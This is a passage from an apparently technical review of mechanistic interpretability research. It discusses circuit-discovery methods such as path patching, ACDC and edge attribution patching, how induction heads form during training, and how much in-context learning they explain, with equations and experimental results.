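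The circuit does not explain why S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". It also leaves out MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

### How the circuit differs in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues traced IOI the same way in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found Name Movers that depend on S-Inhibition heads, which depend on earlier heads that detect repetition. In Pythia 160M, induction heads detect the repetition without duplicate-token heads, while larger models use both.

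The other difference concerns copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that appeared earlier and that the model is already about to predict. In GPT-2 small, they work against the correct name. In Pythia, both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads help the correct name by mostly lowering the score of the name that occurs twice. They do this without using the S-Inhibition heads' output, so Pythia has a second route to the answer that bypasses the Name Movers.

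A head counted in this analysis only if it scored above 10 percent on a test of its supposed function and ablating it lowered the logit difference. This excludes heads that have the right pattern but no useful effect, as well as heads that help in some way the functional tests do not cover.

### Does the circuit account for the whole answer?

Path patching can show that each connection matters without showing that the connections together are enough. Faithfulness tests that. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the test for circuits made of edges. They run the model on a clean prompt and feed each component $v$ a mixture:

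$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Faithfulness is the recovery score used in patching, with the circuit's score $m$ in place of the patched one and the full model's clean and corrupted scores written as $b$ and $b'$:

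$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

The score depends on how the prompts are corrupted. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the circuit has 2.4. If the corrupted prompts use a third name and the model gives both original names equal logits, $b'$ is 0 and the circuit scores 80 percent. If the corrupted prompts swap the names, $b'$ is −3.0 and a circuit with the same logit difference of 2.4 scores 90 percent. Studies of IOI use both kinds of corruption, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

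Wang and colleagues tested whole heads instead of edges, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages from the three-name prompts. Their 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, recovering 87 percent of it. On this measure alone, a 13-head version that left out the backup and negative heads did better, coming within 0.1.

Completeness is a stricter test that can separate the two. The circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ should still perform alike after losing the same set of heads $K$, whichever set that is:

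$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \approx 0$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. If $K$ is the Name Movers, the full model recovers through its backups but the 13-head circuit cannot, so the gap is large. The 26-head circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or one whole class of heads. Then Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original score. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that even the larger circuit misses. According to Tigges and colleagues, researchers seldom run this test because of its complexity and cost.

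Researchers can also measure the faithfulness of one circuit on several sets of weights. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used path patching to find a circuit in Llama-7B for prompts such as "The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the". Heads at the two mentions of the box label pass along the position of the right object through two value connections. Another group of heads carries that position to the last token and feeds it into the queries of the final group, which attends to "apple". The circuit's 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent, while random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right.

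The same 72 heads recovered 88 or 89 percent of the accuracy of two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Yet separate searches in those versions found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original 72. A high score for an old circuit on new weights therefore shows that the old heads still perform the task, but other heads may have joined them. The same caution applies when testing a circuit from one checkpoint on another.

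### Searching edge by edge

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the work with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full model and goes from the output back toward the input. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. The edge stays out for good if

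$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

$G$ is the full model's output, and $H$ and $H_{\text{new}}$ are the outputs of the remaining circuit before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had found. The algorithm does worse when heads are redundant. If either of two heads is enough for the answer, removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. The second is then essential and stays, so the order of testing determines which head ends up in the circuit.

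ACDC also tends to miss the negative heads in IOI. If the score is the logit difference, removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit looks harmless or even helpful. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds.

ACDC's threshold can determine whether the circuit it returns performs the task at all. In a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the full network has 1,377 edges and a logit difference of 0.48. At one threshold, ACDC returned 258 edges with a logit difference of 0.58. At a higher threshold, it returned 34 edges with a difference of −1.7, which means the small circuit gave wrong answers higher logits than correct ones. The hand-made reference circuit, with 37 edges, had a difference of −1.6, so agreement with a published circuit is weak evidence that a search has worked.

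### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the score changes when an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradients for the whole model. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is the change in activation times the gradient:

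$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M(x)$$

$M$ is the score, such as the logit difference, $x$ is the clean prompt and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so that negative heads can stay in.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But EAP's estimates of patching effects were poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

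EAP fails when the score is flat around the clean activation. Suppose the score rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, corrupting the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates that corrupting the edge has no effect.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the corrupted and clean prompts' embeddings, $x'$ and $x$:

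$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

If the activation in the example changes in proportion to the blend, five blends put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, so five steps still underestimate its size, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Blending also makes KL divergence usable, because on an unchanged clean prompt the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero.

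Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and circuits built from true patching effects were sometimes more faithful than both. Hanna and colleagues also warn that sharing most components with a known circuit does not guarantee faithfulness. An IOI circuit without the four S-Inhibition heads would still contain 85 percent of the IOI heads, but its Name Movers would lack their main source of information about which name to avoid.

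### The cost of scanning many checkpoints

Exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge for each prompt, according to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. With the 70 IOI prompts that Tigges and colleagues used, a model with as many edges as GPT-2 small would need about 4.5 million forward passes at one checkpoint and 700 million over Pythia's 154. EAP-IG with five blends needs roughly 12 passes per prompt, or about 130,000 over all 154 checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues chose it for this reason, while acknowledging that slower patching methods are more accurate. Even with EAP-IG, they left the two largest Pythia models out of the search.

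The savings may come at the expense of the heads in the middle of a circuit. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, compared EAP with edge pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. When they removed about 94 percent of GPT-2 small's edges, the methods gave these results on IOI:

| Method | Logit difference | Time in seconds |
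|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | 4 |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 3.42 | 1,579 |
| Edge pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 |

At high sparsity, EAP lost some of the S-Inhibition heads. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the heads' cooperative role, since each head scores low on its own even though the group is essential. The combined method kept all four S-Inhibition heads because it used EAP only for a first, generous selection. The loss is hard to see in the logit difference, because the EAP circuit's 3.13 is still 88 percent of the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the full model, though on a different set of prompts.

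In a scan over training, an S-Inhibition head could therefore drop out of the discovered circuit at one checkpoint because its score fell below the cutoff, even though the head still worked. Path patching at that checkpoint would show whether it did. The evidence comes from one task in one model, and Gu and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, which might do better.

### How large should the circuit be?

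A search ranks edges, and researchers then have to decide how many to keep. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contained 1 to 2 percent of the edges and recovered at least 85 percent of performance. Tigges and colleagues used binary search to find the smallest circuit that met their 80 percent cut-off, with sizes ranging from a single edge to 5 percent of all edges. Binary search tries a size in the middle of the range, then moves to smaller sizes if the circuit passes or larger sizes if it fails.

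Binary search is reliable only if adding edges never makes a circuit worse, and negative heads can break that condition. A circuit with 200 edges might pass, then fail at 300 because the extra edges bring in a head that makes the right answer less likely, and pass again at 500. The search could settle near 500 and never try 200. Some of the changes in circuit size between checkpoints could come from this alone.

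### How much circuits vary from one search to the next

Méloux and colleagues treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it would change with a new sample. They redrew the prompts 100 times and repeated the search. They also paraphrased the prompts, changed the corruption and varied the method's settings. Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, nearly every source of variation produced very different circuits.

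Gradient estimates are only part of the cause. Exact patching effects also varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, so an edge's average depends on which prompts are sampled. The cutoff then turns small differences in score into differences in which edges the circuit includes. With a cutoff of 0.100, for example, a tiny shift can swap an edge that scores 0.101 for one that scores 0.099.

Some of this instability may be avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared EAP-IG with a modified method, CEAP, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP gave more similar circuits across the four sets and was about equally faithful. The paper also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, so a search over mixed templates may return a blend that no single prompt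 uses. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a procedure whose circuits overlapped by 97 percent on average when the random seed changed, but nobody has shown the same for language models.

Researchers usually compare circuits from different checkpoints using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. An index of 0.67 between neighboring checkpoints may mean that the model has reorganized, but it is no sign of change if two searches at a single checkpoint, with fresh samples of prompts, also give 0.67. Repeating the search within a checkpoint provides this baseline, and gradient methods reduce the computation enough to make that practical.

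### Searching before the model can do the task

A search returns a circuit even when the model has not learned the task, because it can always rank the edges, and some set of them will usually reproduce most of whatever score the model has. Suppose an early checkpoint has an average logit difference of 0.05 on IOI, which could easily be chance with 70 prompts. Under the 80 percent rule, a circuit needs to score only 0.04, and a few edges that happen to favor the right names in those prompts may be enough. Tigges and colleagues searched every checkpoint and say that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

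KL divergence does not solve the problem, because it measures how closely the circuit matches the checkpoint's own output, and an early checkpoint's output is mostly a preference for common words. The search may then find edges that produce this preference but have nothing to do with choosing between two names.

A model can also strongly prefer the wrong name, as Pythia 160M does around step 2,000. A circuit that reproduces this preference may describe a real mechanism, but one that produces the wrong answer. Plotting its size on the same curve as that of the later IOI circuit would treat two different mechanisms as one.

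Conmy and colleagues devised a control that could help. They shuffled the weights inside a small model that could do induction, which destroyed the ability but kept general features such as the typical size of the activations. Then they searched the shuffled model for a circuit that reproduced the original model's output. All the methods did clearly worse than on the intact model, as they should. But two older methods tested alongside ACDC still made some progress toward reproducing the output, especially when they set removed activations to zero, which suggests that they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

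The same control would work at each checkpoint, along with random circuits of equal size like those Prakash and colleagues used. If the discovered circuit does no better than these controls on prompts not used in the search, its list of heads is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

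## When do induction heads form, and what do they need?

Induction heads are the best-studied case of circuit formation, partly because they appear so early in training that it is practical to retrain small models to study how they form. Most later work responds to a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures how much extra context helps a model by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats. Early in training, the score stayed below 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as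 at the 50th. Models of very different sizes ended near the same score.

In the same window, prefix-matching scores rose and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which lack induction heads, had no bump and showed little in-context learning.

The changes on single tokens also looked like the effect of a copying head. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing repeats of "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

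No scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings coincided with the window, and a few small models trained on different data went through the same change. But all the other models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so their shared timing is weaker evidence than 34 independent runs would be.

### Causal in small models, correlational in large ones

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model:

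| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal grades are based mainly on more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. There are no ablations for the full-scale models because each ablation needed 10,000 examples at every checkpoint, and the total compute required grows faster than model size.

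These ablations kept every other head's attention pattern as it was in the intact model. They therefore hide most of what previous-token heads contribute through the induction heads' attention, and that contribution is counted as the induction heads' alone.

Oddly, removing most other heads raised the score, probably because the damaged model predicted ordinary text worse, which left more room for context to improve its predictions.

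For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on timing and on examples of what individual heads do. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored as an induction head on random tokens but also matched abstract patterns. Given labelled phrases such as "April fish" and "January bird", it put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier phrases of the same type. They treat such cases only as a sign that induction heads could do more than copy.

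### Smeared keys

If induction heads cause the rise in in-context learning, making them easier to build should move the rise. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the architecture. For each head $h$ they added one trainable number $\alpha^h$, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k^h_{j-1}$$

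The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. When the weight is near 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of the preceding "Vernon". This gives the head the one-place shift that normally comes from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so one layer is enough for an induction head.

One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. If induction had been only one of several major causes, part of the rise in in-context learning might have stayed at its original time. But the effect was smaller in larger models, and the experiment can't rule out that they later come to rely on something other than induction.

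### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Smeared keys replace one part of the circuit, and *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined the other parts too. Its models had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could find the last character's label, 0, only in the context. The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had seen, and its accuracy stayed at 50 percent for a while before rising quickly to 99.99 percent.

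Singh and colleagues divide the circuit's work into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the attended label to the output.

They clamped a step by setting its activations to their ideal values from the start of training, and trained the rest by gradient descent. In these tests, the second layer had only one active head. They clamped step 1, for example, by fixing one head's attention entirely on the previous token, and clamped all the matching by fixing the second-layer head's attention on the correct label. They clamped copying by using that head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the logits for those labels.

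| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Sudden drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention (step 1) | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar drop, slightly shifted |
| First layer (steps 1 and 2) | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (values in step 3, and step 5) | All matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
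| All matching (steps 1, 2 and 4, and queries and keys in step 3) | Copying | Smooth decline |
| First layer and copying | Query-key matching | Nearly smooth decline |

A perfect previous-token attention pattern by itself had little effect on when induction heads formed, although researchers often use that pattern to track progress toward an induction circuit. The timing changed substantially only when the head's output was also in place.

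Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: attending and copying in the first layer, matching queries to keys in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. When the model has to learn only one of the last two, the loss declines smoothly, or nearly so. None of these clamps left only the first-layer subcircuit to be learned, so the evidence that it is learned smoothly is less direct.

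A toy calculation shows how smooth parts can produce a sudden drop. Suppose the model must make the product of three numbers equal 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The speed at which $a$ grows is then

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, the factor $bc$ is 0.01 and $a$ barely changes. If both are already 1, $a$ initially grows about a hundred times faster. In an ordinary run, all three start small, so they grow slowly at first and then faster as their values increase. This example doesn't show whether drops in real language models are as sudden as they look.

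Analyzing saved checkpoints can fail to reveal this structure. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect matching, and measured how well it copied. Copying improved suddenly across these checkpoints, even though it improves smoothly in a run that has perfect matching from the start. During ordinary training, copying gets little useful gradient until matching works.

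### Many heads for one job

All eight second-layer heads in the full model showed some induction behavior. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy to about 98 percent, so the other seven together could replace it. Keeping only the strongest head also gave about 98 percent. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head, it reached near-perfect accuracy whichever head they chose, but later than the full model. The extra heads aren't needed to solve the task, but they seem to speed up learning. How quickly a head learned alone did not predict how early it emerged in the full model. The second head to emerge in the full model was among the slowest when trained alone.

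The connections between the layers were many-to-many. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could by itself bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. A search for one previous-token head paired with one induction head would have missed most of these connections.

Adding image classes slowed the model's learning of query-key matching but made copying no harder, while adding labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

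### Three numbers that describe the circuit

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the learning process mathematically for a similar task. The model receives $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each, and each layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it.

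They proved that the weights can move in only 19 directions during training, however many weights the model has. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or position vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient then has the same symmetry, so each block of the weight matrices must take a simple form with one or two adjustable numbers.

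In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching item.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output the label it has found.

A model that could change only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ learned slightly faster than the full one. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in this reduced model, for large $N$, $\gamma$ emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. $\beta$ emerges next and $\alpha$ last, both after times proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the complete circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof also assumes that the input vectors are perpendicular and that the question always concerns the last pair.

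The model learns the numbers in this order because each needs a signal to learn from. Untrained attention averages over the whole context, and that average contains a weak trace of the right label, about $1/N$ of the total, so the model first learns to output it. Then $\beta$ can improve, but the first layer also only averages, so $\beta$ depends on two weak signals and its gradient is about $1/N^2$. Once both are in place, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

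In this model, the previous-token step happens in the earliest layer involved but is learned last. Real language models seem to learn it earlier. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the steps separately during pre-training and found that linking a token to its predecessor became usable before matching did. A likely reason is that ordinary text gives the model other uses for the previous token, such as joining the pieces of a word, while the artificial task doesn't.

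An experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* fits this explanation. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training. Random initial weights may therefore favor certain heads for the role once information about previous tokens is available.

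### Predicting the onset from batch and context size

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of transformers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes $B$, the number of sequences per update, and context sizes $C$, the number of tokens per sequence. They took the onset to be the point where the best prefix-matching score begins its steep rise. The number of training tokens at onset followed

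$$N_{\text{onset}} \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the onset at about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it puts the onset at about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. Larger batches therefore mean that induction heads start to form after fewer updates but more tokens. The onset predicted for Pythia is earlier than the usual estimates of 2 billion tokens or more, probably because those estimates are for heads that have already become strong.

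Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This could explain why the models in the 2022 study shared a window, if they used similar batch and context sizes. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this is partly because both counts include the number of tokens per update.

Longer contexts delay the circuit in the theory of Muşat and colleagues, but here they make it form in fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and point out that a longer context has several effects. It makes the right token harder to find, but it also adds tokens to each update and provides more repeated word pairs to learn from. In the theory, each update uses the average over all data, so extra tokens can't improve the gradient, and each sequence has only one question. A longer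 context therefore mainly makes the right token harder to find.

A model whose induction heads form earlier is not always better. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size while holding the number of training tokens fixed, the final loss improved up to a batch size of 64 sequences and then got worse, while the onset of induction heads kept getting earlier or leveled off.

### What the training text must contain

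Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often text repeats itself. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after some B has followed it. Reliability is the chance that B follows again. In texts sampled from natural word-pair statistics, induction heads formed roughly when

$$\text{reliability} > 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If 10 percent of tokens are such repeats, B must follow again about 37 percent of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1 percent are, B must follow again about 89 percent of the time. When B followed again only 10 percent of the time, no induction heads formed at any repeat frequency tested, so the repeats must also help predict the next token.

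Repetition was also not enough to form induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score, in artificial text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, although other measures showed partial copying. Categories of similar words and a natural distribution of word frequencies mattered only near the boundary.

Şahin and colleagues changed the training loss instead of the text. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary data but ignored the loss wherever a repeated pair of tokens made the next token predictable by copying, which was 31.7 percent of positions. In this model, only one of 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at any point, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. At step 5,000 it copied random sequences with 13 percent accuracy, against 94 percent for the ordinary model. A control that ignored the same number of random positions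 also reached 94 percent, so training on fewer positions did not cause the drop.

Models also form fewer induction heads when something else does the copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and were better at copying.

### Training examples that speed up formation

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the individual training samples that build an induction head. They estimated the influence of a sample $z$ as

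$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

$\theta$ covers only the weights of the chosen head, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the sample $z$, $f$ measures how well the head does induction, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The result estimates how much $f$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training. It leaves out any effect the sample has through other heads, such as the previous-token head.

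They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when induction heads form. Ignoring the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed the heads' formation or weakened them for a time. Duplicating such samples made the heads form sooner, while random samples had no comparable effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database rows and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times.

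Induction heads do not depend on a few special documents, though. The influential samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from later steps worked just as well when moved earlier. Prefix-matching scores kept rising even when training left out 95 percent of the samples in the critical period. In the retraining experiments, all versions eventually reached similar scores, so the selected data affected how quickly the heads formed more than the scores they finally reached.

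Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model write programs that generate text with the same repetitive structures. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the training interval by 10 to 16 percent, depending on model size. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than patterns found with the larger model itself.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues used the same influence method to choose data for a longer run. Samples chosen with a checkpoint saved while the circuit was forming worked better than samples chosen with the finished circuit. They then trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, starting with 1.2 billion selected tokens and continuing with ordinary training. After 82 billion tokens, it matched the final validation performance that a normally ordered run reached at 100 billion, and it stayed ahead to the end. Both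 runs used the same data overall, so the gain came from the order.

Stronger induction heads do not guarantee better in-context learning. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz mixed short random sequences and their repeats into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Induction activity generally increased in the two smaller sizes, but performance on tasks with examples in the prompt did not consistently improve. Predictions on natural text got worse at every size, which may be partly because the random sequences replaced some of the natural text in training. In the largest models, removing the top induction heads cut scores on simple function tasks by 19.5 percent after training on natural text alone and by 9 to 15 percent after training on the mixed text. The repeats seem to have made the induction heads more redundant.

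### How much in-context learning do they explain?

Much of the later disagreement arises because researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's loss falls over the course of a long text. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several examples of a task and the model must solve a new example.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models. Function vector heads write a summary of the task into the residual stream. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, replace a head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely.

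Induction heads and function vector heads overlap little, but function vector heads usually rank in the top 5 to 10 percent of heads for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, and vice versa. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing function vector heads hurt it badly. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. When measured by falling loss instead, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size.

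Other experiments support a larger role for induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* reported performance losses of up to about 32 percent on abstract pattern tasks after removing a small share of them, but it did not separate out heads that also carry function vectors. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. The models had to learn those sequences from repetition within the prompt, and induction should matter most in that kind of task.

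The evidence is mixed even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head clearly hurt copying in OPT 125M and Pythia 160M, but had weak or no significant effects in GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. Backup heads may explain the weak results in GPT-2.

Chen, Luo and Pan found that the data changes that sped up or delayed induction heads moved in-context learning in the same direction. This is causal evidence from training itself, but it relies on the falling-loss measure, which Şahin and colleagues showed mostly reflects copying. When they counted only positions that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared even in the ordinary model.

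The model trained with little reward for copying also did well on tasks whose answers never appear in the prompt, such as naming the capital of a new country after five examples. Across 34 tasks it averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When the examples could not contain the target answer, it did better than the ordinary model, scoring 22.1 percent to 15.1 percent. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same time.

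*From Copying to Composition* (2026) found a similar separation when it silenced Pythia's 16 strongest induction heads. Accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 66 to 26 percent in one test and from 81 to 56 percent in another. Accuracy on new combinations rose only slightly, from 3 to 7 percent and from 5 to 11 percent, so the heads were not what prevented the model from forming new combinations.

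Induction heads therefore appear to explain much of the early gain from repeated text, but much less of few-shot learning in larger models. They could still help other heads develop, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Function vector heads still developed in the model that Şahin and colleagues discouraged from copying, which suggests that induction heads don't have to appear suddenly and widely first. But that model still had some prefix matching, so a weaker form of induction may be enough.

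## Do the same heads carry a circuit throughout training?

Induction heads usually form in the first few percent of training, so they have most of training left in which to change. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had scored highly for induction earlier in training, so at least some heads change function. The model's answers alone can't show this, because a circuit could keep working while other heads replace some of its original ones.

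### Three ways to follow a circuit

Researchers can trace the heads of the final circuit backward through the checkpoints, trace the first heads that qualify forward, or search every checkpoint afresh. These approaches can give very different pictures of the same model. In this invented example, nine heads pass the cutoff for a circuit at one checkpoint or another:

| | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
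| Heads that a fresh search finds | A B C E F G H | A B C D E I | A B C D |
| Backward: final heads present | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Forward: first heads still present | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The circuit looks nearly complete from the start of training if we trace the heads found at the end backward, but it seems to lose heads over training if we trace those found at the start forward. Both methods miss head I, which passes the cutoff only in the middle of training.

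The same difference separates recall from the Jaccard index. If $S_1$ is the early set of heads and $S_2$ the final set,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_2|} = \frac{3}{4}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|} = \frac{3}{8}$$

The four early heads that later drop out lower the Jaccard index but don't affect recall. A search early in training would find most of the final heads, but more than half of the heads it returned would be gone from the circuit by the end of training.

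A head with a score near the cutoff can cross it by chance, so a large change in score is better evidence of turnover than a crossing is.

### Heads that trade places in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits again at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The four tasks were IOI, completing a span of years with a later year, choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The last two depend mostly on MLPs, so most of the study's findings about heads come from IOI and the year task.

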